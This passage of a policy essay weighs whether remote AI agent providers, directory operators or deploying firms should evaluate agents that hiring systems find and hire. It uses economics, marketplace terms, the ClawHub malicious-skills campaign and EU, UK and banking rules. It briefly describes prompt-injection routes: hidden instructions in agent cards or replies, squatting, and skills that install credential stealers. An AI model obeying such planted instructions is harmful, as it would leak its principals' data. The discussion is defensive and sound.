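| Good | $100 | $70 | 5% |
| Middling | $60 | $45 | 30% |
| Bad | $20 | $5 | 60% |

Every agent is worth more than it costs to run, so if hirers knew which was which, all three kinds could sell at a profit. If hirers cannot tell them apart, they will pay no more than the average worth:

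(100 + 60 + 20) ÷ 3 = $60

A good agent costs $70 to run, so its provider leaves the market. The remaining agents are worth an average of ($60 + $20) ÷ 2 = $40, which is less than the $45 that a middling agent costs to run, so the middling agents leave too and only the bad ones remain. With full information, the three kinds of agent would have created gains of $30, $15 and $15. The market now produces only the last $15, so three quarters of the possible gain is lost, even if nobody has lied.

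Real markets usually do better than this, because buyers learn from experience and tell one another. A staffing firm would soon stop using an agent that ranked people who had not applied. But the firm may never learn that an agent rejected better applicants than the ones it picked. False claims also become more profitable if the AI systems that hire agents rely on them, as some models did with the invented awards and reviews in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market.

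If hirers could verify published results, good providers would have a strong reason to publish them. Hirers could then treat not publishing as a bad sign, which would put pressure on middling providers to publish too. Most developers in the AI Agent Index do not publish results, which suggests that this pressure is still weak. Perhaps customers do not ask for the results, or do not know how to interpret them.

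### What the remote provider cannot know

Even an honest remote provider would not know how each hirer uses its agent. It may have tested the screening agent on English-language applications for office jobs in the United States. The staffing firm might use the agent to choose warehouse supervisors in Poland, where it could overlook a forklift licence because it does not recognise the licence's Polish name. The remote provider also can't see that the recruiting assistant removes the dates from CVs before sending them.

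Staufer and colleagues describe a similar gap in HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where businesses build their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use its customers will find, and the customers cannot inspect the model's underlying behaviour. One evaluation can therefore serve every hirer only for questions with the same answer for all of them, such as whether the agent keeps one customer's applications secret from the others.

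The remote provider can reduce this problem by stating exactly what it tested. "Tested on English-language applications for office jobs" is more useful than "accurate and fair" because the staffing firm could see that the tests did not cover its vacancy. The provider could also have the agent refuse tasks outside the tested range. Someone would still have to test the agent on suitable applications to find out how well it chooses warehouse supervisors.

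### Making claims costly to fake

A remote provider can make its claims more credible by agreeing to pay if they are false. Suppose hirers will pay $100 for a screening agent whose provider promises $200 whenever the agent does a job badly. A good agent fails 5% of the time, so the promise costs its provider an average of $10 per job. After running costs of $70, the provider earns $20. The provider of a middling agent has running costs of only $45, but the promise would cost it $60 per job, so it would lose $5. The provider of a bad agent would lose $25. Only the good agent's provider can profitably make the promise, so hirers can treat the offer as evidence that the agent is good.

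A warranty works only if both sides can agree on what counts as doing a job badly. It could easily cover a ranking that includes someone who never applied, or a result that arrives a day late. It would be much harder to write one that covers choosing the second-best supervisor. The remote provider must also be traceable and have the money to pay claims, since a company that opened last week under a false name can promise any amount.

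Penalties for false statements have a similar weakness. The warning on the federal form concerned wilful falsehood, so a supplier that believed the results of a careless test might escape punishment. A company could also avoid learning about age bias by not testing for it. A duty to evaluate would therefore have to specify some of the tests, or at least make the company declare which obvious ones it had not run.

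The remote provider could also let outsiders check its claims. It might give testers an account to submit thousands of invented applications, and show them the agent's instructions and logs under a confidentiality agreement. Many developers already allow something similar for security. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had a programme for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, in some cases for a reward. However, such programmes are usually meant for finding ways to break into a product, and might not cover a researcher's finding that the screening agent marked down older applicants.

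Outside testing is also informative only if the remote provider cannot choose what the public learns. HubSpot had a security company, PacketLabs, try to break into Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results. A customer therefore knows that Breeze was tested, but not what the testers tried or whether they succeeded. If the remote provider wants hirers to rely on its evaluation, it should publish the failures too and identify the version of the agent that produced them.

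## The case for the directory operator

A remote provider knows its own agent best, but it profits from praising that agent. The directory operator knows less about each agent, but it deals with all of them and usually has less to gain from any one of them. If the operator set and enforced conditions for listing, the recruiting assistant would search only among agents that someone other than the seller had checked.

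### What the operator can see and do

Suppose the screening agent returns a strange ranking to each of 40 staffing firms. Each firm sees one bad result and may assume it was chance, while an operator that collects complaints sees all 40. The operator can also compare listings. If 30 screening agents with different company names all take work at the same address, a hirer reading one card would not notice, but the operator could find them with a simple search.

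The operator can check an agent once on behalf of all hirers. The remote provider can do this too, but the operator has less reason to overstate the results. The operator can also remove an agent from everyone's search results within minutes. A staffing firm that catches an agent leaking CVs can stop using it, but doesn't know which other firms to warn.

Many operators earn money from their listings. Under Google Cloud's vendor agreement, Google collects what customers pay for a product and gives the seller a share. A company that takes part of each sale can pay for some checks on the agents it lists, and it seems fair to ask it to. But the same income gives it a reason to list as many agents as possible.

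### Kinds of directory

The operator's power to do any of this depends on how the directory works. In *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) compared the designs of five systems for listing agents and tools, but did not test them. They said their own teams were deploying two of the five, AGNTCY's directory and the NANDA Index, so their praise for these two deserves some caution.

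The simplest design has no directory operator. Under A2A, a remote provider can put a card at a fixed address on its own website without asking anyone. The encrypted connection shows which web domain the card came from.

The MCP Registry is a central registry of tools rather than agents. A publisher signs in with an account at GitHub, the code-hosting site. To use a name based on a web domain, the publisher must also prove control of the domain by adding a record to its settings. The registry stores only descriptions of the tools. It leaves hosting the code, and any scanning of it, to package registries such as npm and PyPI, from which developers download software.

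AGNTCY's directory and the NANDA Index spread the work among many computers and organisations. AGNTCY names each record by a hash of its contents, so altering a record changes its name. The NANDA Index holds signed pointers of at most 120 bytes, each leading to a longer document about an agent. Outside bodies sign the claims in that document and can revoke them or let them expire within minutes. The operator of such an index could leave all assessment to those bodies.

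Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, the fifth design, lets a company's administrators manage the company's AI agents much as they manage employees' accounts. It is a directory of identities within a business, so it does little to help a staffing firm find a stranger's screening agent. A commercial marketplace, which Singh and colleagues did not cover, helps firms find such agents.

| Kind of directory | Example | Who decides what appears | What a listing establishes |
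|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published card | A2A card on a company's website | The remote provider | Which web domain published the card |
| Central registry | MCP Registry | Anyone who passes the identity check | Which account or domain published the description |
| Distributed index | AGNTCY's directory, NANDA Index | Publishers and the registries that take part | Who signed the record, and that it has not changed since |
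| Company directory | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The company's administrators | That the company manages the agent's identity and access |
| Commercial marketplace | Google Cloud Marketplace, AWS Marketplace | The operator | That the product passed the operator's review |

Marketplaces are the only kind of directory whose operators routinely review other companies' products before listing them, so the case for giving operators the duty to evaluate agents is strongest there.

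### What two large marketplaces check and disclaim

Google Cloud Marketplace sells A2A agents for use in Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces. The remote provider keeps the agent in its own account on Google's cloud, according to *A developer's guide to publishing agents in Gemini Enterprise* (Walia and Dantas, 2026). Before publication, Google validates the agent card and reviews the agent's functionality, security and pricing. Google Cloud's listing requirements prohibit known vulnerabilities and malicious code, and products must be ready for business use. The requirements don't set a standard for how accurately a screening agent must rank applicants, or require it to treat men and women alike.

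The vendor agreement also covers changes after listing. The seller must tell Google within 30 days if a change breaks the listing requirements or makes its supporting documents untrue. If Google finds a breach, the seller has 60 days from Google's notice to correct it. An agent that screened 1,000 applicants a day could assess 90,000 people in the two periods combined. Google may remove a product much sooner, and without notice if it thinks waiting would cause harm. But if the remote provider told its agent to reject anyone with a gap in employment, the change might not breach a listing requirement, and Google might never hear of it.

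After the 60 days, Google may reduce the seller's share of the revenue to 80% until the product complies. This gives the seller a reason to correct the fault, but Google earns more from each sale in the meantime.

In its customer terms, Google Cloud makes no promise about the "performance, functionality, continued availability or security" of other companies' products, or about the accuracy of listings. Once a customer's data reaches the seller, Google no longer controls it. The terms generally limit Google's liability to $25,000 or what the customer paid for other companies' products in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Customers in Europe and some other regions have additional terms.

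Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells agents in two forms. AWS's *AI agent products* explains that a customer can run an agent in its own AWS account as a container, a package holding a program and what it needs to run, or send work to an agent on the seller's servers. AWS's guidelines require sellers to scan containers that go into a buyer's account and show that the containers have no critical vulnerabilities. The guidelines set no matching scan for software that stays on the seller's servers, although AWS reviews the product and its description. In April 2026, AWS added security policies for seller-hosted services, covering data protection, vulnerability management and incident response.

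AWS's terms for sellers, updated on 30 September 2026, let AWS review or test any product at any time and remove it for any reason. The seller remains "solely responsible" for what it sells. AWS also tells buyers that it is not a party to their agreements with sellers.

Both companies reserve wide powers to check agents but disclaim responsibility to buyers for the results. Their checks may still be careful, since even a careful inspector may not want to guarantee what it inspected. But a staffing firm cannot demand a test that AWS merely "may" run. A legal duty to evaluate would require AWS to run it.

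Neither marketplace currently works like the open directory in the recruiting example. Walia and Dantas explain that on Google's marketplace, one administrator buys the agent, another registers it in Gemini Enterprise, and each user then authorises it. These steps give the staffing firm several chances to ask questions before its assistant can send any applications. A directory that let the assistant hire agents without such steps would need to do more of the checking itself.

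### The malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace

Open registries have attracted attackers for years. In 2018, a volunteer who had taken over event-stream, a popular npm package, added a component designed to steal Bitcoin. Users had trusted the package because of its long history, but that history was no evidence about its new maintainer. Package registries have since strengthened logins and scanned more of what people upload, while the main app stores review apps before listing them.

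ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw, had fewer safeguards. It offers skills, which here are packages that people install. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was open by default and let anyone upload. Many malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and persuaded users to run commands that installed programs for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys.

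Koi Security exposed malicious skills on ClawHub at the start of February 2026. SC Media reports that Koi researcher Oren Yomtov, working with an OpenClaw assistant called Alex, audited all 2,857 skills then listed there and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Of these, 335 seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

Other security companies produced different figures. Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* counted at least 1,184 malicious skills. ClawHub still held 3,498 skills after a large removal, but dividing Antiy's count by that total would not give the malicious share, because many of the malicious skills had already been removed. The companies looked at different times and may have used different definitions. They also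 sell protection against such attacks, so they gain from publicity about them. Still, several of them reported malicious skills separately, so the problem is hard to dismiss as marketing.

The campaign supports the argument that an operator can see what hirers cannot. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News said that all the skills in it used the same control server. A user who installed one skill had nothing to compare it with, but someone who examined the whole collection could find the link. ClawHub's operators were best placed to do this, but an outside company did it first. OpenClaw did not add a way to report suspicious skills until afterwards. Its operators then hid some malicious skills from search, but Antiy found that they had missed others.

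### Why a remote agent is harder to check

ClawHub's skills were files on its own servers, so its operators could have scanned every skill and given every user the version they had checked. A directory of remote agents has only the agents' cards. It can confirm who owns an agent's address and scan the card for hidden instructions, which would help against the attack that Fu and colleagues demonstrated. But it cannot scan the program that reads the applications. That program could be harmless on the day of the review and start copying CVs the next day.

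App stores have a milder version of this problem. An app can fetch new content from its maker's server after the review, but the store at least holds a copy of the app.

The operator could test the agent from outside by sending it invented applications. Repeating the tests at random times, from accounts that look like ordinary customers, would make cheating harder. But if the operator tests an agent every 30 days, a fault that appears at a random time between tests will last 15 days on average, even if the next test is certain to catch it. Some faults would also escape the tests. The operator could notice that changing an applicant's age changes the ranking, but not that the agent sends a copy of each CV to another company.

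A directory operator could also collect information from inside the remote provider's systems. AWS does some of this through Vendor Insights, which it describes as a near real-time dashboard of a product's security. The dashboard covers areas such as data privacy and access control. This information could reveal that a provider had weakened its protection of stored CVs, but not whether its agent ranked them well.

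The operator could avoid most of the problem by accepting only agents that it can hold and scan. Since November 2025, customers have been able to buy A2A agents on AWS's marketplace and run them on AWS's own agent-hosting service (AWS, 2025). An agent run this way is no longer fully remote, since the customer chose where it runs. But many companies would refuse to hand over their software, and an agent delivered this way may still call a language model hosted elsewhere.

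Installed skills are more dangerous than remote agents in one respect. Unit 42 warns that a malicious skill can gain complete control over the identity of the agent that installs it, including that agent's logged-in accounts. A remote agent receives only what the hiring system sends, so it cannot read the recruiter's passwords unless the assistant passes them on. The assistant might do so if it obeyed an instruction hidden in the remote agent's reply.

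### Minimum duties for a marketplace

Responding to the OpenClaw case, Bouzoukas (2026) argues in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* that a marketplace's own records should show what ran, what access it had at the time, what it changed, and when it was stopped. In Bouzoukas's example, a small finance team installs an extension to reconcile invoices, and a week later a supplier calls because the extension has forwarded a confidential attachment. Without a record of what the extension did, the parties to the dispute would have to guess.

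Bouzoukas, a technologist who works on platform governance, proposes six duties. They concern extensions that people install, so a directory of remote agents would have to adapt them. The right-hand column lists possible adaptations.

| Duty | For an installed extension, as Bouzoukas proposes | For a remote agent |
|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher | Confirm who published the extension, track versions and detect changes | Confirm the company and its control of the address; require notice of new versions |
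| Clear access disclosures | List what it can access and do, and grant only the permissions it needs | List what data it needs, where it sends them and which other agents it may hire |
| Restricted defaults | Run sensitive actions in a limited mode and prevent rapid repetition | Largely a job for the system developer, which controls what the hiring system sends |
| Records for users | Show what ran, what access it used and what changed | Record which card each hirer received and when; the hirer must record the task |
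| Kill switch | Disable the extension so that it actually stops | Remove the agent from search and cancel any credentials the directory issued |
| Removal deadlines and notices | Act within a stated time and tell affected users | The same, if the operator knows who hired the agent |

Marketplaces would also publish the share of extensions that have a verified publisher and clear disclosures, and how long they typically take to disable and to remove an extension after someone finds it is malicious. Companies can manipulate such figures, so Bouzoukas wants independent reviewers to check samples against the underlying records.

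The proposal is an opinion article and gives no evidence that marketplaces with these controls suffer less harm. But the duties are modest, and any large directory could probably meet the identity duty. The four questions are much harder for a directory of remote agents. Once the recruiting assistant has the screening agent's card, it contacts the agent directly, and the directory operator sees none of what follows. Even after the operator delists the agent, the assistant could keep using a saved address.

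An operator that also issued credentials or relayed messages could answer more of the questions and stop an agent more reliably. But it would then learn which companies hire which agents, and it might handle the applications too. The staffing firm would have better records but would have to trust one more company with its applicants' data.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, already regulates online marketplaces. Under Article 30, a marketplace where consumers can make contracts with traders must identify each trader before letting it sell. The marketplace must collect the trader's contact details, proof of identity, payment account and any trade register entry. It must also obtain a promise that the trader will offer only products and services that comply with EU law. It must then make its best efforts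 to check that the information is reliable and complete, for instance by consulting free official databases.

This would make it harder to sell screening agents under a false name, but it would not require anyone to test an agent. Under Article 31, the marketplace must make reasonable efforts to check at random whether an official database already lists a product or service as illegal. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor the information a service stores or to look actively for illegal activity. A host is not normally liable for illegal material it does not know about, provided it acts promptly once it finds out.

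Under Article 7, a service does not lose its liability protection merely by investigating voluntarily and in good faith. This partly addresses the concern an operator might have that vetting agents would make it liable for what it learns. The operator still has to act on anything illegal it finds.

A directory that stores remote providers' cards and shows them to the public is probably a hosting service covered by the Act, in which case anyone could notify the operator of an illegal listing. The rules on identifying traders apply only to marketplaces where consumers can make contracts, and the Act defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession. A staffing firm is not a consumer, so these rules would not cover a directory that serves only businesses. They would also not cover most marketplaces run by small companies.

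The law is less clear if a private person's shopping assistant hires an agent. The rules could apply if the assistant made the contract through the directory on its owner's behalf. If the directory only supplied an address and the two systems agreed terms elsewhere, it might not count as a marketplace. The Act does not mention software that shops for people, so a court would have to decide. Whether a directory might also be a "distributor" under the EU AI Act is a separate question.

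In the recruiting assistant's case, the Digital Services Act requires the directory to provide a way to report illegal listings but little else, and it does not require the directory to evaluate the quality of the remote agent's work.

### Agents without a directory, excluded rivals and misleading badges

A duty on directory operators would not cover agents that the hiring system finds without a directory. If the software company has stored the screening agent's address in the assistant, or the assistant reads the card on the remote provider's website, no operator is there to check the agent. Remote providers could avoid a strict directory by publishing their cards themselves.

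An assistant that needs an unfamiliar agent has to find its address, and the obvious place to look is a searchable index, such as the registries planned under Agentic Resource Discovery. The operator of such a registry could at least remove agents known to be malicious, as web search engines do with some dangerous sites, but testing every agent the registry crawls would be impractical. Marketplaces that select and sell agents should therefore have a greater duty than indexes that only find them. The system developer would still have to control hires that bypass both.

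Vetting also gives large platforms power over their competitors. Google sells its own agents and models, and requires sellers in its marketplace to host their products mainly on its cloud. Agents that appear in Gemini Enterprise must also use either Gemini or another model that runs through Google's platform, according to Google Cloud's guide for sellers. A screening agent hosted on another company's cloud would be ineligible, however good or safe it was. If the law required every directory to vet agents, an operator could present commercial conditions like these as safety measures. A small directory might also close because it could not afford the tests.

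The best reply is to separate the two kinds of condition. The law could require an operator to publish its safety criteria, apply them to its own agents, give reasons for refusing an agent and allow an appeal. The Digital Services Act already makes hosting services explain why they removed a listing as illegal or contrary to their terms. Bouzoukas acknowledges that minimum standards could protect established companies if compliance depended on a proprietary badge, but argues that smaller marketplaces can meet the proposed duties and that reviewers can verify compliance without special access. That is plausible for confirming a company's identity or keeping records, but much less so for testing whether thousands of agents do good work. Requiring such tests would favour the largest operators.

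Hirers may also read too much into a listing or a badge. Google Cloud offers a "Google Cloud Ready - Gemini Enterprise" designation for agents that meet its "highest standards for performance and quality". AWS gives a special mark to products that run entirely on its cloud, but the mark doesn't measure how well they work. A recruiter in a hurry might take either as proof that a screening agent is fair. An AI system might too, given how some models responded to fake credentials in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market.

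Removing badges would not solve this, because hirers would probably treat the listing itself as a recommendation. A more useful badge would give the date of the check, the version of the agent and a short description of the tests. A badge that read "Company identity confirmed on 3 March; ranking of applicants not tested" would do little to promote the agent, but the staffing firm could see from it what it still had to find out. The operator should also write the badge in a form that software can read, so that the system developer can program the assistant to refuse agents whose checks are too old or do not cover the task.

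## The case for the organisation or person who deploys the hiring system

The staffing firm could learn from a specific, dated badge what the directory operator had checked, but it would still have to decide whether those checks were enough for ranking 400 job applicants. The firm knows more than anyone else involved in hiring the agent about what depends on the result, which is the main argument for giving the deployer the duty to evaluate.

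The staffing firm chose the task, and it could have used the same assistant only to draft emails, where a bad remote agent would do little harm. The firm also knows that the supervisor will work nights and must hold a forklift licence, and it will later learn how well the people it placed did the job.

The firm also supplies the data. Applicants sent their CVs to the firm, and most have never heard of the company that runs the screening agent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data a "controller", and one that handles the data for it a "processor". Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protecting the data. The staffing firm would normally be the controller, so it should check the remote provider before its assistant sends any applications. This duty covers how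 the provider handles the CVs, but not how well its agent ranks them.

SCL's *When AI Acts* points out that controllers are harder to tell from processors when several organisations supply parts of an agent system. A remote provider that kept the CVs to improve its own product would probably be a controller for that use.

The firm also benefits from the hire. Suppose a well-tested screening agent charges $100 for the job and an untested one charges $40. If the firm had no responsibility for the choice, it would save $60 by hiring the untested agent, while the applicants would suffer from any bad ranking. Regulators of banks and other industries therefore commonly insist that a company remains responsible for work it outsources. The EU AI Act also gives deployers of high-risk AI systems some duties of their own.

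But a firm can be responsible for a choice without being able to judge it. If the staffing firm can neither see which agents the assistant considers nor turn hiring off, its only real decision was to buy the assistant. The case for having the firm evaluate agents is much stronger if it can control which ones the assistant may hire.

### How banks check their suppliers

Banks have long had to investigate the companies they depend on. In June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on how US banks should manage relationships with other companies. The guidance does not have the force of law, but bank examiners review how banks manage them. It describes five stages of a relationship, and the agencies expect banks to do more when a relationship supports a critical activity. The table applies the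 stages to the recruiting example.

| Stage | What a bank does | What the staffing firm could do | What happens when the hire takes seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Weighs the benefits of using a supplier against the risks | Decide whether any outside agent should rank applicants | The assistant decides during the job that it needs help |
| Selection | Investigates the supplier's finances, experience, security and use of subcontractors | Ask for the results of bias tests and try the agent on old vacancies | The assistant reads a card that the seller wrote |
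| Contract | Negotiates performance standards, audit rights, use of data and liability | Forbid the remote provider to keep CVs and require notice of new versions | The assistant accepts standard terms, or nobody agrees any terms |
| Monitoring | Follows the supplier's performance and any changes | Compare the agent's rankings with how well recruits did | The job ends before there is much to follow |
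| Termination | Plans how to move the work and recover or destroy its data | Obtain confirmation that the remote provider has deleted the applications | The task closes, but the remote provider may still have the CVs |

Planning is the easiest stage for the firm to manage, because it can decide in advance which tasks the assistant may pass on. Selection is harder. If a supplier withholds information a bank wants, the US guidance advises the bank to document what it could not learn and consider how to reduce the resulting risk. The firm could similarly set its assistant to refuse any agent without published test results, but so few prominent agents have them that the assistant might find none to hire.

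Hiring a new agent each time also weakens monitoring. If the assistant uses 40 different agents for 40 vacancies, the firm gets one result from each and learns little about any of them. If it uses one agent 40 times, the firm might notice that the agent never shortlists anyone over 50.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has bound banks, insurers and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025. Before signing a contract for information and communication technology (ICT) services, a company must assess the risks and carry out due diligence on the supplier. It must put the contract in writing and enter it in a register. If the services support critical or important functions, it must also plan how to leave the supplier. The company remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations at all times.

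DORA probably would not cover every hire by a bank's AI system. It defines ICT services as digital and data services provided "on an ongoing basis", which might exclude a single task that lasts a few seconds. The rules would then leave out some of the hires that receive the least scrutiny. The US guidance does not have this gap, because it covers any business arrangement with another company, with or without a contract.

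A deployer could complete the first three stages in advance for a small group of agents and let its system choose among them in seconds. This would preserve most of what banks do, but the system could no longer hire an agent outside the group. A small staffing firm would still lack a bank's specialist staff. Much of a bank's due diligence also checks whether a supplier is solvent and secure, which is little help in judging whether a screening agent picks good supervisors.

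### When the remote agent hires another agent

Suppose the screening agent sends Polish CVs to another company's translation agent, which sends the scanned pages to an agent that reads text from images. The staffing firm may have assessed the screening agent, but the applicants' data have now reached two companies it has never heard of. If each of the three companies has a 5% chance of mishandling the data, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

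1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Banks face the same problem with their suppliers' subcontractors. Under the US guidance, a bank should consider how well its supplier oversees them, but it is not expected to examine every one itself. It can also use the contract to require notice or approval before the supplier adds another subcontractor. In the recruiting example, the staffing firm would ask the remote provider how its agent chooses the agents it hires.

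Under DORA, a contract for a service that supports a critical or important function must state whether the supplier may subcontract that service, and on what conditions. More detailed rules, in force since July 2025, require suppliers to give notice of material changes so that the financial company can assess them and object. The European Commission rejected a part of the draft rules that set conditions for monitoring the chain of subcontractors, because it went beyond what DORA had authorised.

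The GDPR, which also applies outside finance, requires a processor to get the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. If the authorisation is general, the processor must announce any changes so that the controller can object. An agent that hires a translator mid-task leaves no time for this. The remote provider would have to name the translator in advance or keep personal data out of what it sends the translator.

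The staffing firm could forbid the remote provider to pass applicants' data to anyone else. Many large companies now go much further and ban their suppliers from using AI agents at all, in a clause that has become almost standard, according to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*, a law firm's commentary. The commentary criticises these bans because they prevent a supplier from using an agent even for its own invoices, with no access to the buyer's data. A ban only on passing on applicants' data would avoid that problem, but the firm could not easily detect a breach from the result alone.

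### The common-law duty to choose a contractor carefully

The common law has dealt with a similar question about human contractors. In the United States, a person who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for harm that the contractor negligently causes. But under section 411 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a hirer who fails to take reasonable care to choose a competent and careful contractor may be liable for physical harm to others. This applies to work that risks physical harm unless it is done skilfully, and to the performance of a duty that the hirer owes to other people.

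The amount of care needed in hiring a contractor depends on the danger of the work and the skill it requires. A householder can usually hire an established plumber for an ordinary repair without much investigation, but a company that needs to demolish a building next to a school should investigate contractors more thoroughly.

Suppose a warehouse's AI system hires a remote agent to direct its forklifts, and a forklift injures a visitor. The agent is not a legal person, so the contractor would be the remote provider. A court might ask whether the warehouse took reasonable care when it let software choose a contractor for dangerous work based on the contractor's own description. The warehouse would have a better answer if it had limited the choice to agents with a good safety record.

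The parallel has limits. Section 411 concerns physical harm, so it would not help an applicant whom the screening agent unfairly rejected. Discrimination law is more likely to help, because it can apply to a staffing firm's selection methods even if another company supplied them. Under Section 411, the injured person must also show that the incompetence that made the choice careless caused the harm. If a reasonable check would have found nothing wrong with the remote provider, failing to check did not cause the injury. This is a serious problem for claims about new agents, which have no record to check. State courts also differ in how they follow the section, and it creates liability after an injury rather than a separate duty to test.

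### What UK regulators expect of deployers

UK regulators have also put responsibility on the businesses that use AI agents, but they have mostly considered the agents a business itself uses or offers, not the other agents that those agents might hire.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has come closest to describing a duty to evaluate. Under its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), a business is as responsible for its agent's actions as for an employee's, even if another company supplies the agent. A business that does not check that the supplier took appropriate steps to train the agent to comply with consumer law may itself break the law. The business should also have people review the agent's work regularly and correct problems quickly. Breaches of consumer law can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance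 itself is not legally binding (RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, 2026).

The CMA's guidance does not mention agents that a business's agent hires. If a shop's refund agent passed a claim to a remote agent that wrongly rejected it, the shop would probably still be responsible to the customer. But the shop could not check how a supplier had trained the remote agent if it did not know about the hire. Because the guidance is about customers, it would probably do little for the 400 job applicants.

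In the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the CMA works with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Information Commission (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The DRCF's discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) does consider systems in which several agents work together. It warns that limited transparency and errors that spread between agents can make it harder to establish responsibility. It suggests mapping such systems and setting clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The DRCF did not intend the paper as a statement of policy.

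The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators wrote that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". They also told businesses to think about who is responsible if something goes wrong. An organisation could therefore hardly excuse a bad hire by saying that its AI system chose alone.

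### The launch of Meta's Muse

On 24 November 2026, Meta launched Muse in the UK, a personal AI agent that can shop, book travel and send emails. According to CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says*, Muse has been downloaded more than 10 million times since its US launch in September. It works through apps the user has authorised or through retailers' websites, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*. Meta says that Muse cannot buy anything or send an email without the user's approval, and that a separate "security agent" checks its actions against the user's permissions. Using these apps and websites is different from finding an unfamiliar agent in a directory, but a personal agent that could do that would raise many of the same concerns.

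The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. The Paypers reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm builds an AI system or another company supplies it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* quotes the FCA as expecting firms to demonstrate "that you understand the systems you use", including their autonomy and risks. A bank would struggle to demonstrate this for an agent that its own system had found a few seconds earlier.

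The FCA also told firms to prepare for customers who send AI agents to deal with them. Firms should work out how to establish that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. This advice covers agents that approach the firm, not agents the firm hires. The FCA's work in this area is continuing, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a plan for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. The same article reports a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

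The ICO's statements cover more kinds of company. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) says the ICO expects organisations that develop, deploy or integrate consumer agents to be able to show how they comply with data protection law, and to identify and reduce risks to users and the wider public. "Integrate" might cover a company that connects its assistant to someone else's agent, although Malcolm does not discuss hiring. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. In the *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the ICO's chief executive held Meta responsible for Muse's compliance and announced that Meta had agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting.

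The regulators intend to keep assessing Muse after its launch. LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta's AI assistant* reports that Meta changed its consumer terms after talks with the CMA, and that the CMA's chief executive said the regulator now had to examine how Muse works in practice. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) suggests that a business using another company's agent should specify in the contract which changes require notice, testing or approval, such as a new connection to a third party. If each newly hired agent counted as such a connection, an assistant with access to an open directory of agents could trigger a review several times an hour. The business would then have to approve agents in groups or stop its assistant from hiring new ones.

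### The cyber agencies' guidance

Government cyber security agencies have dealt more directly with agents from outside the organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies treat tools and other agents as third-party components that can bring risks into a system. They warn that attackers can publish a malicious agent under a legitimate or similar name, which they call "squatting", and that persuasive descriptions can influence which tools an agent selects.

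The agencies recommend verifying that components come from trusted sources before adding them, and keeping a registry of trusted ones. Systems should deny access to any agent missing from the registry of trusted agents. An agent should not pass on work without approval, and each delegation should expire at a set time and leave a record of who authorised it. People should decide in advance when the system needs human approval, so that the system cannot decide this itself.

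A staffing firm that followed this advice could let its assistant choose quickly among agents the firm had already approved, but not search an open directory and hire whatever it found. The rules on delegation would help the firm trace what its own assistant had passed on. The firm still couldn't use them to find out whether the screening agent had hired a translator, unless the remote provider kept similar records and agreed to share them. The agencies acknowledge that operators cannot always see long chains of delegation.

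The agencies assign only part of this work to the deployer. They direct their advice on verifying components mainly at developers and vendors, and suggest that operators may want to use it when choosing products. Operators have more of the responsibility for limiting access, monitoring the system and deciding who answers for its errors.

The agencies also advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Ranking 400 job applicants meets neither condition, so a firm that followed the advice literally would not give the work to any AI agent, whether hired or its own. The agencies have good reason to be cautious, though many firms will probably find the advice too strict. The agencies warn that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably, and a staffing firm is unlikely to do better than the specialists.

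### Small firms and consumers

The main objection to giving deployers the duty is that small ones cannot carry it out properly. A six-person staffing firm cannot inspect a remote agent or justify a $20,000 bias test for one vacancy. If the law required the test, the firm might avoid using remote agents or sign a form without reading it. Large companies could afford real tests, which would give them an advantage.

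Even without testing anything, a deployer can limit which agents its system hires, what they receive and what work they do.

The simplest limit is a list of approved agents, which either the firm or the software company could keep. If the firm relied on the software company's list, it would have to find out who checked the agents, what they checked and when. It could do this in an afternoon, without a laboratory.

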